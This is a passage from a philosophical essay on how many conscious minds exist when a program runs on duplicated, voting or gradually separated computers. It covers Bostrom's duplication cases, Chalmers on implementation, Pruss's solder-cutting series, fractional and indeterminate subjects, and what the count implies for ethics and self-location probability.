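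*Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem* (Klein, 2008) addresses a related difficulty. Consciousness seems to depend on what a system actually does, but which program the system runs seems to depend on its whole structure, including parts that stay idle. Klein proposes defining computation by dispositions, which are tendencies like that of glass to break when something hits it. On this definition, the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that runs the program, so the idle parts are not needed.

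According to Bostrom, who used an earlier version of the paper, this account also puts the duplication at step 3. Before then, the two halves of the wire have no separate dispositions to conduct or block a signal. Afterwards, each half of the computer has a full set of parts with their own dispositions. The claim about the wire is convincing for blocking, since the upper half can't stop a signal that can pass through the lower half, but less convincing for conducting, because the upper half would still conduct if someone cut the lower half away.

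### The switchable divider

Members of the Extropians mailing list, who discussed subjects such as uploading minds to computers, considered nearly the same wire eight years earlier. In *Is the original alive?*, Newstrom (1998) answers questions from Hal Finney, whom Bostrom later thanked for comments on his paper. Finney had described a computer with components twice as thick as necessary, and he and Newstrom had agreed that cutting every component in half would not end anyone's consciousness.

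Finney then added a divider down the middle of each component, which could switch between conducting and insulating. The two halves are electrically identical, so they stay synchronized in either setting. He asked whether a conscious program on this machine would switch between being one individual and being two. Newstrom said that it would, and that if the divider started to conduct again, only one individual would survive, probably a synthesis of the two.

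Next, Finney supposed that the electric fields push electrons only along the wires. Then no electron would cross the divider, even when the divider conducts, so the switch wouldn't change any electron's path. Newstrom replied that in that case somebody must already have divided the circuits and loaded the software twice.

Bostrom's account suggests a better reply. At his step 2, no current crosses the plane either, yet the halves are not separate, because current would cross if one of them were blocked. But Finney's question still raises a difficulty for this account, because someone could flick the switch back and forth, alternately creating and removing a mind, without changing anything the electrons do.

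Newstrom also thought the individuals would notice the change, because they would have to share printers and disks and use different network addresses. This doesn't answer Finney, who had stipulated that the halves behave identically. In Bostrom's version the surroundings are simulated, so there are no printers or disks to share. Finney's last variation was a divider whose insulation could change smoothly, a case Bostrom later developed with leaky insulators.

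### How much circuitry a second mind needs

The engineer could also insulate the computer a little at a time. In what Bostrom calls Case 1, the engineer replaces each gate with two gates side by side, and their outputs join before they reach the next pair. If one gate in a pair lost its connection, the circuit would still perform the same computation. Every gate has a duplicate, but there is no second mind, because a single gate does far too little to have an experience.

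Now suppose that the parallel segments get longer. The first covers two gates before its output rejoins the rest, a later one covers ten, and eventually one covers a large part of the computer and stays in place for a significant time. At some point, a second experience appears, though it might be only a fragment of the original stream, such as the taste of coffee without the sound of rain. By Bostrom's criterion, an insulated parallel segment adds an experience when its computation would have produced that experience if the segment had existed on its own. A segment that replicates the whole computer duplicates the entire stream.

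A system with votes at every component is very similar to the one with doubled gates, but voters combine the parallel outputs. Bostrom doesn't discuss voters, but his criterion implies that triplicating individual gates in this way adds no minds, so a brain simulation built like this would have one mind even though it has three copies of each gate.

Larger modules make the answer less certain. In the computer that Lyons and Vanderkulk divided into 60 modules, each module runs separately until the next vote. Nobody knows how to work out whether a sixtieth of a brain simulation is enough to produce an experience.

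A similar question about time arises when the vote takes place once per frame. Bostrom says that the separation must last long enough relative to the computer's clock speed. Suppose a computer performs a billion steps a second and votes ten times a second, so that each execution runs separately for a hundred million steps. That may be long by Bostrom's measure, but if simulating one second of the mind's life takes a hundred billion steps, it covers only a thousandth of a second of that life. The mind's own time seems to be the better measure, because an inefficient program could run for a hundred million steps while simulating almost nothing.

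### What it takes to run a program

To apply this criterion, we need to know whether a segment runs a program. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out conditions for this in reply to Hilary Putnam. A finite-state automaton, such as the two-bit counter, is a machine defined by a list of states and a rule for which state follows each one. Putnam argued that a rock runs every automaton that has no inputs. Between 12:00 and 12:07, the rock passes through different physical states. By his argument, if we label its states in the odd minutes "on" and its states in the even minutes "off", it runs a program that alternates between on and off, and with other labels it runs a different program.

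Chalmers answers that the labels only describe what happened. To run a program, a system must also be set up so that each of the program's states would lead to the right next state, including states that never come up in the actual run. The rock doesn't meet this condition, because slightly different surroundings could have sent it into a state with no label.

That requirement is too weak. Chalmers shows that, under it, a rock containing a reliable clock and a dial (any part that stays in the state you put it in) runs every automaton that has no inputs. An automaton with inputs is harder to imitate, but a system with a dial and a record of all its inputs can do it if it gives the right outputs, even if it does none of the calculation the automaton is supposed to do.

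He therefore requires the system's state to have parts. Each part of the program's state must correspond to a distinct physical region, we must be able to vary the parts independently, and every combination must lead to the right next combination. The counter's parts are its two bits, which have four combinations. There are two possible inputs, so the machine must satisfy eight conditionals.

A cheat is still possible in principle if every part records the whole previous state. But a system with three parts would then triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers thinks his account should exclude even these systems, perhaps by requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open.

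The rule about regions may not exclude Pruss's composites. The low bit of AB occupies two places, which seems to break the rule, but Chalmers suspects that the rule is too strict, because computers with virtual memory break it and still run programs. He also suggests that a mind belongs to a system together with an automaton, not to the system alone. This doesn't reduce the count either, because A, AB and ABC are different systems even if they run the same automaton. Choosing another theory of implementation may not help, since Shagrir argues that other accounts also allow one system to run several complex automata at once.

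### Testing the seven groups

The intervention test applies Chalmers's idea to the voting system. We imagine changing one part of a candidate and work out whether its other parts would then change as the program requires. Under the unanimity encoding, one part of AB consists of A's low bit and B's low bit, so we have to change both bits. Changing only one would break AB, and the program has no rule for what a broken system does next.

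Suppose all three counters hold 2 (binary 10) at step 2 and receive the input 1 at every step. We change every counter in a group to 1 (binary 01) and leave the others alone. The program then requires the group to hold 2 at step 3 and 3 at step 4. Without the change, the group would have held 3 and then 0. In the frame design, the vote takes place at the end of step 3, and the result replaces the contents of all three memories.

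The table shows what each group would hold at steps 3 and 4. These positions are derived from the counter's rule, and neither Bostrom nor Chalmers published them.

| Group changed from 2 to 1 | Vote on the final output only | Vote once per frame | Vote at every component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B or C alone | 2, 3: passes | 2 (reset to 3), 0: passes only within the frame | 3, 0: fails |
| AB, AC or BC | 2, 3: passes | 2, 3: passes | 2, 3: passes |
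| ABC | 2, 3: passes | 2, 3: passes | 2, 3: passes |
| Groups that pass | 7 | 7 within a frame, 4 across frames | 4 |

If voting happens only at the final output, nothing interferes with the changed machines, so all seven groups pass. If voting happens at every component, changing A alone has no effect on the next step. The voters receive 0, 1 and 1 for the high bit and 1, 0 and 0 for the low bit. They pass on 10, so A's circuits work with the number 2 although A's memory holds 1. Changing A and B together does succeed, because they outvote C, and C's circuits then work with the changed number too. The same holds for every other number and input.

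The four groups that pass are the majorities, the same groups we get by requiring a mind to control what the body does. No single machine passes, but that doesn't make the machines irrelevant. In a faultless run, changing any one of them would not affect the system's later states, but changing any two would.

Voting at every component also weakens the usual argument for a mind in A, which is that A would run the program if we switched off B and C. In this design, A wouldn't. If the voters read a missing signal as 0, for example, they would never receive two 1s and would always pass on 0. A's circuits would then add 1 to 0 at each step, so A would hold 1 for ever. To make A work alone, an engineer would have to bypass every voter, which would separate A from B and C.

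The frame design could give a different result for a mind than for the counter. If the machines receive back only the voted speech and movements, the vote doesn't correct a changed memory in A. A would then continue from that memory as the program requires, so A would pass across frames too.

The test also depends on how strictly we read "would". Suppose the vote concerns only the final output, but an engineer watches A's memory and will restore it immediately if it differs from the others'. In a faultless run the engineer never acts, yet A now fails the test, because the engineer would undo any change. Koons and Pruss use this kind of case to argue against defining functions by conditionals.

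Klein's dispositions may handle the engineer better than counterfactuals do. A's circuits are still disposed to add the input to whatever number A holds, even if somebody is ready to interfere. Voting once per frame seems similar, because it overwrites A's memory but doesn't change the connections inside A. With votes at every component, A's high-bit circuit reads the voter's output instead of A's low bit, so A doesn't have that disposition. If we use dispositions, the single executions therefore fail only when there is a vote at every component.

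### A computer that only copies

Wei Dai (1999) poses a simpler problem about causal dependence in a mailing-list post, *consciousness based on information or computation?* He assumes that two computers independently running the same AI program contribute twice as much conscious experience as one. He then supposes that the second computer only copies the first computer's state after every operation. If consciousness depends on computation, the pair contributes as much as one computer, since there is only one computation. If it depends on information, the pair contributes twice as much, since there are always two copies of the state. Dai asks which is right but doesn't answer.

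If the number of experiences depends on information, it doesn't matter where the vote is taken, because three memories hold the mind's state in every design. But it is then hard to explain why a complete set of backups, or a printed record of every state, wouldn't also add an experience.

The intervention test supports computation. The first computer passes, but the copier fails because the next copy would erase any change we made to its state. However, the two together also pass under the unanimity encoding. If we changed both, the first computer would compute the right next state and the copier would copy it. The test therefore rules out the copier as a separate candidate but doesn't rule out the pair.

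The copier also creates a problem for relaxing the test to save the single executions. Chalmers allows that the conditionals might need an exception for extraordinary circumstances. Someone could count A holding 1 while B and C hold 2 as extraordinary, and say that in normal circumstances, whenever A holds 1 and receives the input 1, it goes to 2. A would then pass even when votes take place at every component. But the copier would pass too, because in normal circumstances it also always has the right next state. If the copier isn't running the program, the exception is too broad.

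### Removing the composites

The intervention test can therefore rule out A, B and C as candidates, but not the composites. It doesn't even rule out the mind made of A and the engineer's lamp when the vote is only on the final output. If we change A's number and leave the lamp on, the combination goes to the right next state.

Voting at every component creates more candidates if a candidate can use different executions for different components. For example, a candidate could combine the low bits of A and B with the high bits of B and C. Changing the low bits of A and B would change the voted low bit, and the high-bit circuits in B and C would respond correctly. Each component can use any of the four possible majorities, so the counter has 4 × 4 = 16 candidates. A program with k components has 4ᵏ, or 1,048,576 when k = 10. A simulated brain in which every component affects every other has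 only seven candidates when the executions are separate.

Bostrom's four steps don't exclude composites either. The whole wire contributes to a mind at step 2, and after the engineer inserts the insulator, every electron follows the same path as before. If the whole computer was conscious before, it is unclear why it would stop being conscious because its halves can now differ. Pruss could say that it stays conscious and that the insulator adds two minds to the existing one.

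To exclude composites, we need the further premise that two candidates have separate minds only if they could be in different states while both still ran the program correctly. The number of minds is then the largest number of candidates that are all independent of one another in this sense. Bostrom doesn't state this premise for overlapping candidates, but his reason for counting one mind at step 2 supports it. He says that the two halves of the wire can't perform different computations. A and AB can't either, since AB can't hold 1 while A holds 2.

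With a vote only on the final output, A, B and C are independent of one another. No larger set of candidates is mutually independent, so there are three minds. With a vote at every component, any two candidates that pass the test share at least one machine at each component, because any two majorities overlap. The two candidates can therefore never be in different states, so there is one mind. There is still one mind with five machines or 501.

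In the frame design, the premise implies three minds within a frame but one across frames. Bostrom's Case 1 suggests choosing between these counts by the length of a frame. If a frame is too short to contain an experience, the separate stretches of computation add none, and there is one mind. If it is long enough for an experience such as tasting coffee, that experience occurs three times before each vote.

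The premise also implies that A and the combination of A with the lamp don't have two minds between them, because they can't hold different numbers. It leaves open which of the two has the mind. Unlike Putnam's clause about swarms of bees, it allows some minds to exist inside others. The bored homunculus in the brain Pruss describes counts as a second mind because it could think about something else while doing the same job.

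Counting candidates that share no parts would give a different result. The two halves of the wire share no copper at step 2, but they still can't differ.

The main objection to the premise is a version of Finney's question about the electrons. In a faultless run, every voter passes on the value that A, B and C already have. An engineer could replace all the voters with plain wires inside each machine, and every memory would go through the same states. Yet the premise implies that this replacement would turn one mind into three. Chalmers mentions a similar doubt from the philosopher Tim Maudlin about whether blocking a connection in an inactive part of a system could change or remove its conscious experience. Chalmers replies that facts about what would happen in other circumstances are part of what makes something a computation, though he thinks Maudlin's argument needs a detailed treatment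 of its own.

A functionalist already relies on such facts to distinguish a working counter from a film of one, so dismissing them here would be inconsistent. But the film never computes anything, whereas A's circuits work at every step in both designs, so it is harder to accept that A gains a mind of its own when the engineer removes voters that never corrected anything. Anyone who finds this unacceptable can adopt Blackmon's assumption about intrinsic properties, but must then explain why the thick wire at step 1 didn't already contain two minds.

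## Gradual separation and answers that are not whole numbers

An engineer could remove the voters one at a time. If removing all of them turns one mind into three, at least one of those removals must change the number of minds, yet no single voter seems important enough to do that. The same difficulty arises whenever small changes lead from one machine to several, and it is a problem for every answer that is a whole number.

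### Cutting the solder

Pruss starts with a mind that runs on electronics, with one chip in each box. In one box, an engineer puts an identical chip beside the first, forks the wires so that both chips receive the same signals, and adds diodes to stop the chips from interfering with each other. The box works as before. The engineer does this to every box, then replaces every wire with a pair. In each pair of chips or wires, the engineer paints one red and the other blue.

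At each junction, a blob of solder now joins a red chip and a blue chip to a red wire and a blue wire. The engineer cuts one blob in half, so that red stays connected to red and blue to blue, but nothing can cross between the colours. The machine works as well as before, because the two chips always did the same thing. The engineer then cuts the other junctions one by one, except those that lead to the outside world. This leaves a red computer and a blue computer that share their inputs and outputs.

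Pruss uses the series against functionalists who deny that two duplicates make up a third mind. The doubled machine had a mind, and no single cut seems able to end it, so the whole should still have a mind after the last cut. The red and blue computers also each run the program, which would make three minds. Functionalists might reply that the original mind ended and two others took its place. Pruss then asks how many cuts this took, and doubts that anyone could give a non-arbitrary answer.

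The principle that one cut never matters implies more than Pruss needs. Suppose the red chips had no mind of their own before the cutting began. If no cut could give them one, they would still lack one at the end, when they form a complete computer. So they must have had one all along, and so must the blue chips. But there were no blue chips when the engineer started, so a mind must have appeared while the engineer was adding them one at a time. Anyone who thinks that one computer has one mind and two computers have more than one therefore has to reject the principle for at least one step, whether a cut or the addition of a chip. Pruss can avoid this by denying that computers have minds, but a functionalist can't.

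The number of cuts is the wrong thing to measure, because the same number can leave independent stretches of very different lengths. A chain of 1,001 pairs of chips has 1,000 junctions. If the engineer cuts the first 500, a red stretch and a blue stretch of 501 chips each can work independently. Cutting every other junction also takes 500 cuts, but leaves no independent stretch longer than two chips. On Bostrom's rule that a parallel segment adds whatever experience it would produce by itself, the long stretch might add something, but the short ones would add nothing.

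This gives functionalists part of an answer to Pruss. As the independent stretches grow, the second stream of experience could gain content, perhaps a taste first and a complicated thought much later. The whole mind would not have to appear at a single cut. But the taste would still occur once before a particular cut and twice after it, so the difficulty remains on a smaller scale.

### A computer that a switch divides

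Finney's switchable divider made the change reversible. A later thought experiment does the same with a computer that runs on water, whose parts are easy to divide. A stream in a pipe stands for 1 and an empty pipe stands for 0. In an AND gate, two input pipes face each other. If both carry water, the streams collide and fall into a cup that leads to the output. If only one does, its water shoots past the cup and down a drain. Swapping the drain and the output makes a gate that gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. If the inputs to this second gate are the output of an AND gate and a stream that is always on, it gives 0 only when both inputs to the AND gate are 1. Enough copies of this combination can compute anything an ordinary computer can, apart from limits on memory.

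Each gate has the same shape from front to back, as if cut from a thick board. A thin, rigid sheet can therefore slide through all the pipes and gates at once and split every stream lengthwise. Once the sheet is in place, there are two complete computers, one behind the other, each with half the water. Food colouring added to the front one does not reach the back one. Pressing the button again withdraws the sheet, and the streams merge.

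If each computer has its own experience, pressing the button adds a mind without adding any water. Each further sheet would add another until the channels became too narrow to work. Some people expect the quantity of experience to depend on the quantity of matter or energy that produces it. A theory that located consciousness in the energy of a physical field could meet this expectation, because dividing the field would divide the original consciousness into two smaller amounts. Functionalists have no such reason to count each computer as half a mind, since each would perform the same computation with less water.

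A supporter of Unification will say that the sheet adds no experience until the two computers differ, and that the smallest noticeable difference then adds a whole one, as with Kent's glitches. If the second experience instead appears gradually as the engineer makes the back computer more different, it is unclear which computer contributes the fraction, since each differs from the other by the same amount. One could answer that the fraction belongs to the pair, as the distance between two towns does. This answer is coherent, but the number of experiences is then not always a whole number.

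The button splits the gates all at once, but the engineer could instead slide the sheet in slowly, so that it splits some gates before others. That would repeat Pruss's series. The engineer could also use a sheet full of holes and fill them in gradually, which resembles Bostrom's Case 2.

### A leaky insulator

Bostrom had already argued that the second mind appears when an engineer insulates the two halves of a computer's wires from each other. In Case 2, the insulation starts too thin to block any current and gradually thickens. He models the insulation as a set of chance devices, one for each component, that let a signal cross with probability p at any given time. There is one computer when p is 1 and there are two when p is 0.

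If chance sets each device only once, before the program starts, some parts of the computer are insulated for the whole run and others are not. We can then ask which parts are large enough to produce an experience by themselves, as we did with Pruss's junctions. The same applies if the devices change only a few times.

The harder case is when the devices change constantly. If p is fairly large, signals keep crossing and the halves cannot act independently. But every device might, by luck, block its signal throughout a run. With only ten devices, each changing ten times and blocking half the time, the chance of this is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. Such a run would be far less likely in a simulated brain, but still possible, and during it the two halves would be as separate as perfect insulation could make them.

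Bostrom counted one mind in the case of his imaginary plane, though nothing crossed the plane, so by his reasoning the lack of any exchange between the halves isn't enough to make two experiences. He suggests that a system needs some reliability to run a program, since otherwise it produces the right states only by chance. Reliability comes in degrees, so it seems that duplication must too. The halves of Pruss's machine could duplicate more or less of an experience, whereas here the degree of duplication varies but is the same for the whole experience.

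### Perfect runs on unreliable parts

To examine this idea, Bostrom considers a single computer with unreliable parts. One of his examples is an AND gate that follows its rule 95 per cent of the time and otherwise picks an output at random. If it picks 0 and 1 equally often, it gives the right output 97.5 per cent of the time. A run of 1,000 steps on such gates would be free of errors about once in a hundred billion attempts. Bostrom focuses on these rare runs and distinguishes three kinds.

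In two of the kinds, the parts have a reliable core that can fail by chance, as in his discussion of faults. If no core fails, the computer runs the program and there is one mind.

If some cores fail but happen to give the right outputs, the computer only mimics the program. In the example, a run that looked perfect would contain about 26 of these lucky faults on average, so almost every perfect-looking run would only mimic the program.

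The remaining kind of computer has gates that are probabilistic by nature, so it has no cores and no faults. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 with probability 0.99 when both inputs are 1, and outputs 0 with probability 0.99 otherwise. Suppose every gate happens to give the output an ordinary gate would have given. We can imagine a series of these computers, from one with perfectly reliable gates to one whose gates output 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever their inputs. The first computer runs the program, but the last does not. A sharp boundary between them would be implausible, because making the gates very slightly less reliable would then remove all the experience at once. The experience also can't disappear piece by piece, because the same uncertainty affects every part of the program.

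Bostrom concludes that an experience can vary in amount without feeling any different. He thinks "intensity" would be a misleading word for this, because an intense pain feels different from a mild one. A computer with moderately unreliable gates might have 0.85 of a mind, and coffee would taste the same to it as to a whole mind. He answers the objection that an experience either occurs or doesn't by saying that systems that have experiences could have different amounts of them, just as sticks have different lengths, so the amount could shrink smoothly to zero.

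But nothing in the argument shows how to calculate a number like 0.85. Suppose we score a gate 0 if it tosses a coin and 1 if it is perfect. A gate that is right 99 per cent of the time then scores 0.98, so the computer might have almost a whole mind. An equally natural measure of reliability is the chance that a run of 1,000 such gates is correct throughout, which is only 0.004 per cent. On that measure, the computer would have almost no mind. Bostrom gives good reasons to reject a sharp boundary, but he doesn't say what we should measure.

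Rejecting Duplication wouldn't avoid the problem, because it arises with only one computer.

### The case against a sudden jump

Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue more generally that the number of subjects need not be a definite whole number. One of their examples, which they take from Luke Roelofs, joins two brains by adding one neural connection at a time until there is a single subject. They see four options for any series like this:

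- The number of subjects is the same, and above zero, at every stage.
- There are no subjects at any stage.
- The number changes suddenly at one stage.
- The number changes without a sharp boundary.

Roelofs accepts a constant number of subjects, because he thinks every combination of things is a subject. In the series of Pruss and Bostrom, a supporter of Unification can also accept a constant number, since the two halves never differ. People who think that consciousness doesn't exist can answer that there are no subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson assume that neither of these answers is right for every series, which leaves a choice between a sudden change in the number and a gradual one.

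One objection to a sudden change is that each step in the series can be as small as we like, while the difference between one subject and two seems huge. Anyone who believes in sudden changes must also make the very strong claim that no possible way of joining two subjects passes through an unclear stage, even for a nanosecond. Changes that look sudden, such as water freezing or a beam snapping, have intermediate stages on close inspection. Integrated information theory always gives a whole number of subjects, but only by accepting sudden jumps in that number.

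Someone who thinks the number of minds jumps from one to two could give Pruss a principled answer by placing the jump at the last cut, since only then can every signal in the red computer differ from its blue counterpart. But then one connection among billions would determine whether there was one mind or two, even if the two computers' signals had never differed.

### Between one mind and 201

*Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2023) describes a system based on Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*. A computer in orbit constantly communicates with 200 humanoid robots on the planet below. If the computer and the robots each do a lot of their own thinking and exchange only brief messages, there are 201 minds. If the signals are so fast and detailed that it hardly matters where processing happens, there is one mind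 spread over 201 places. Some systems between these extremes don't clearly have one mind or 201.

Some of these systems use votes. In one example, sixteen of twenty robots judge that half the flowers in a field are blue, and the other four judge that 70 per cent are. The orbiting computer might accept the majority's figure and send it back to all twenty. The four could then adopt it, as an execution does when a voter overwrites its memory, or they could compromise on 60 per cent. An engineer could program them to move any fraction of the way towards the majority's figure, so the vote's influence is a matter of degree.

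An AI system could have this kind of structure by accident. Schwitzgebel argues in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* that nothing requires an AI system to make information available either to all of its later processes or to none.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) distinguish between intermediate and indeterminate numbers of subjects. An intermediate number is definite but not whole. If a global workspace of size 1,000 gave exactly zero subjects and one of size 2,000 gave exactly one, a workspace of size 1,500 might give a half. A number is indeterminate when there is no fact about which of several whole numbers is right. A system might have exactly 0.3589 of a subject, or it might be indeterminate between zero and one without having any particular fraction.

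They argue only that some systems would be in one of these two conditions. They say that the philosophers they talk to usually find indeterminacy easier to accept, and they admit that it isn't obvious what could make 0.8 the right fraction rather than another. But they have never seen a well-developed argument against fractions from anyone who takes a naturalistic view of consciousness.

Even a definite average could mislead, because calling the system halfway between 1 and 201 subjects "101 subjects" would make it sound like a crowd of 101 ordinary people. If some robots were more closely linked to the orbiting computer than others, a list of link strengths would describe the system better than any single number.

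### Imagining a fraction of a subject

Many people will object that such subjects are inconceivable. Schwitzgebel and Nelson develop the objection with the example of a man called Marcel, who tastes a madeleine in warm tea and remembers his days in Combray. If we remove the warmth and the taste, Marcel has fewer experiences, but he is not a third of a subject. We can make the remaining memory as faint as we like, and it will still be an experience until it disappears. There seems to be no state between having an experience and having none.

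They reply that meeting the objection would require a contradiction. If it isn't definite that there is a subject, there is no definite way it feels to be that subject, so any definite feeling we imagine will be the wrong one. Partly unified experiences raise the same problem. When we try to imagine a taste and a warmth that are neither fully together nor fully apart, we unite them by imagining both. A creature with partly connected brains in its tentacles might be able to imagine them in a partly connected way. We can't because of the limits of our own imagination, which also keep us from imagining a bat's echolocation.

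This reply defends the idea of indeterminate subjects well, but it doesn't help much with Bostrom's fractions. A mind of 0.85 has definite experiences, which are easy to imagine because they are the same as a whole mind's. But we can't say what would be different if the number rose to 1. The mind's thoughts and reports would also be the same, so neither the mind nor anyone else could notice the change.

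Pruss denies that the extra mind in his series could exist to a degree, as he did for the one that depended on the watchers. He concedes that there may be no definite point between flowers and humans at which minds begin, but argues that a mind that thinks about general relativity whenever A does isn't a borderline case of thinking.

He is right that the extra mind cannot be a dim version of A, but neither Bostrom's fractions nor indeterminacy requires it to be dim. On Bostrom's view, the thoughts stay the same while their quantity changes. As for indeterminacy, we can know the heights of two peaks and still be unsure whether they are one mountain or two, and we could be equally unsure whether half-separated machines produce one sophisticated thought or two. Indeterminacy seems the safer reply, since it doesn't need a quantity of experience that nobody could detect.

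### Voting more and more often

The same reasoning applies when three executions vote more and more often. Suppose the simulated mind drinks coffee for ten seconds, and simulating each second takes a hundred billion steps. At first the voter compares only the final outputs. The engineer then keeps halving the time between votes, and after forty halvings there is a vote at every step. If separate minds must be able to go on differing while they run the program, there are three minds at the start of this series and one at the end. The engineer could also add the votes one at a time. Anyone who thinks the number of minds changes in a jump would then have to say that one extra vote among a trillion merged three minds into one, even though that vote changed nothing in a faultless run.

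Bostrom requires the machines to stay separate for long enough, which makes the change more gradual. An experience occurs three times only if each machine can complete it between votes. Suppose, for illustration, that tasting the coffee takes a tenth of a second and following a particular thought takes three seconds. The thought then needs a longer gap between votes than the taste does to occur three times.

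| Time between votes, in the mind's own time | Tastes of coffee | Occurrences of the thought |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| 1 second | 3 | 1 |
| 0.01 seconds | 1 | 1 |

With a vote every second, there are three tastes but only one thought. Each taste is presumably unified with the thought, but the tastes are not unified with one another. Most philosophers assume that two experiences that are each unified with a third must also be unified with each other, which would make this case impossible. Schwitzgebel and Nelson leave open the possibility that this assumption is false. If it is, we could count three overlapping subjects that share a thought.

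They also describe a case that makes this count look unnatural. Two brains share a million experiences and differ only in that one has a green dot at the edge of its vision and the other has a red one. It seems better to call this one slightly disunified subject than two. In the voting system, the experiences that the subjects don't share are exactly alike, so there is even less to tell the subjects apart. As the votes become more frequent, the machines share more, until it is no longer useful to say that there are three of anything, though no particular vote has to mark the change.

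The table still has sharp boundaries, because the number of tastes falls from three to one when the interval drops below a tenth of a second. We could smooth these out by adapting Bostrom's leaky insulator and letting each vote reach the machines with probability p. The number of tastes might then be indeterminate for intermediate values of p, or it might fall smoothly from three to one. If it passed through two, that would not mean two machines had minds and the third did not, since all three are in the same position.

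Unreliable gates would also make the number of minds fractional. Suppose each gate is right 99 per cent of the time and scores 0.98 on the scale we use. Three separate computers would then have 2.94 minds between them. If the engineer triplicates every gate and adds perfect voters, each voted result is right 99.97 per cent of the time, and the system has 0.9994 of one mind. Voting would leave fewer minds, but the one that remained would be closer to whole. Real gates are reliable enough to make this effect negligible, so if the number of minds in an actual triple isn't whole, the likely cause is how often its machines vote.

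## What the count changes in ethics and in probability

### An hour of pain in triplicate

Suppose the simulated mind has a severe toothache for an hour while A, B and C run without a fault. The system produces one hour of toothache if it contains one mind, three hours if it contains three, and seven on the subset count. On the last two counts, someone who judges events by total suffering should be willing to pay three or seven times as much to prevent this toothache as to prevent the same one on a single machine.

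The answers move further apart as the number of machines grows. On the subset count, twenty executions contain 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 sufferers. Each new machine adds more harm than the last, because it can be combined with every existing group. A third machine adds four minds, and a twenty-first adds 1,048,576. Pruss's composites don't need any connection between their parts, so the twenty-first machine would add as much harm even if it were on another planet.

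Suppose a doctor can stop the toothache in twenty machines running in lockstep, or stop an equally bad toothache in a million different people, but not both. On the subset count, the doctor should help the machines, because they contain more than a million sufferers. The doctor could more easily reduce that number by giving each machine a slightly different memory of some old telephone number, since under the unanimity encoding a group stops counting as a sufferer as soon as its members' states differ. Only twenty sufferers would then remain, but all twenty machines would still have exactly the same toothache.

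It is hard to believe that this treatment would relieve anybody. But the example refutes the subset count only if the badness of a pain is proportional to the number of subjects who feel it. If composites can share their members' pains, as Roelofs's account might allow, we can add up the three pains and ignore how many subjects feel them.

Pains are hard to add up when minds share them. If surgeons linked two people's nerves so that they shared every sensation in one hand and nothing else, a hammer blow to that hand might cause only one painful sensation, yet it would seem about as bad as two separate injuries. A plausible explanation is that pain is bad largely because of its effects on the rest of a mind, such as fear or an inability to think about anything else, and the two people don't share those effects. A and AB would share all of them, so we can count the injured hand nearly twice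 without counting the toothache seven times. If each composite has its own pain, this explanation doesn't help, and the doctor's choice is a serious problem for the subset count.

Overlapping minds are a problem for this kind of ethics far beyond the voting system. Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, considers adding up the welfare of every subset of the universe. With about 10⁸⁰ atoms, there would be 2 to the power 10⁸⁰ subsets, including one made of half his brain and half a stranger's. Even if only connected systems counted, his body and his body plus a cubic centimetre of air would still be separate candidates.

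In practice, Tomasik picks the most obvious levels of organisation, counts the most unified systems at each level and weights each system by how sentient it seems. He calls this approach "hacky". In the voting system, the obvious levels are the three machines and the whole, which gives four candidates. He also asks whether pairs of cells should count in addition to individual cells. If pairs of machines count too, there are again seven candidates.

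Another proposal, which he finds somewhat promising, is to count only the smallest systems that carry out a given kind of feeling. With a vote on the final output, these are A, B and C. With a vote at every component, no single machine passes the intervention test, so the smallest systems are the pairs AB, AC and BC. There are still three, but they overlap.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares the moral importance of different species, examined the related hypothesis that a brain might have conscious subsystems with experiences the person is unaware of and so cannot report. It did not recommend acting on the hypothesis for now.

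### Multiplying minds without adding matter

The water computer, which a sheet can divide lengthwise at the press of a button, raises a different worry. If Duplication is true and the computer is running a mind in pain, pressing the button doubles the suffering and pressing it again halves it, even though no water is added. If the mind is happy, a hundred sheets would turn one pleasant hour into 101 pleasant hours.

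A functionalist should find this no stranger than a modern computer running thousands of programs on less hardware than a single program needed in 1950, even if it seems to take too little material to be real.

Withdrawing the sheet is harder to judge. If doing so turns two minds into one, it is more like a general anaesthetic than a killing, because the remaining mind remembers everything that either mind experienced and the engineer can separate them again.

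Unification avoids the multiplication but allows an equally strange way to reduce suffering. Suppose three simulated people have pains of 10, 10 and 6 on some scale, a total of 26. Curing the third person would reduce the total to 20. If an engineer instead raised the third person's pain to 10 and then made all three minds identical, there would be a single pain of 10 under unification. Someone who wanted to minimise suffering would then have to prefer this to the cure.

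So under the subset count, an engineer can reduce the number of minds in pain by making the machines differ, and under Unification by making them alike, without easing the pain on any machine. Neither trick works if we count executions, which is a point in favour of three. But people who reach three by requiring causal independence count only one mind when there is a vote at every component, so the engineer could turn three toothaches into one by installing voters that never correct anything. To rule out all three tricks, we would have to count every complete run of the program, whether or not the runs are independent.

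These tricks work only on minds that are, or could become, exactly alike. Companies often run many copies of one AI system, but the copies usually talk to different people, so their states soon differ. If such a system had a mind, a thousand separate copies, each in a different conversation, would have a thousand minds under Duplication, and also under Unification once their experiences differed. The subset count would also be a thousand, because a group of copies that are all in different states is broken under both encodings. Copies that start from the same saved state run identically until their inputs first differ, and the answers give different counts for that period. If three servers process one conversation in lockstep to guard against faults, the counts differ for the whole conversation.

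### The chance of being in the triple

Suppose a single machine and a triple are both running the same mind. You know you are one of the minds on these machines, but you can't tell from your experience which one. If you give each mind equal credence and the triple contains k minds, the chance that you are in the triple is k/(k + 1). This is 1/2 if the triple contains one mind, 3/4 if it contains three and 7/8 if it contains seven. If we replaced the triple with twenty machines and used the subset count, the chance that you were on the single machine would be less than one in a million.

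Betting does not necessarily reveal which credence is correct. Suppose the triple controls one body with one wallet, and the single machine controls another. Everyone is offered a ticket that costs 80 cents and pays a dollar if the buyer is in the triple. The minds all think alike, so either both bodies buy the ticket or neither does. If they buy it, the triple gains 20 cents and the single machine loses 80. Across both wallets, the bet breaks even when the ticket costs 50 cents, however many minds are in the triple.

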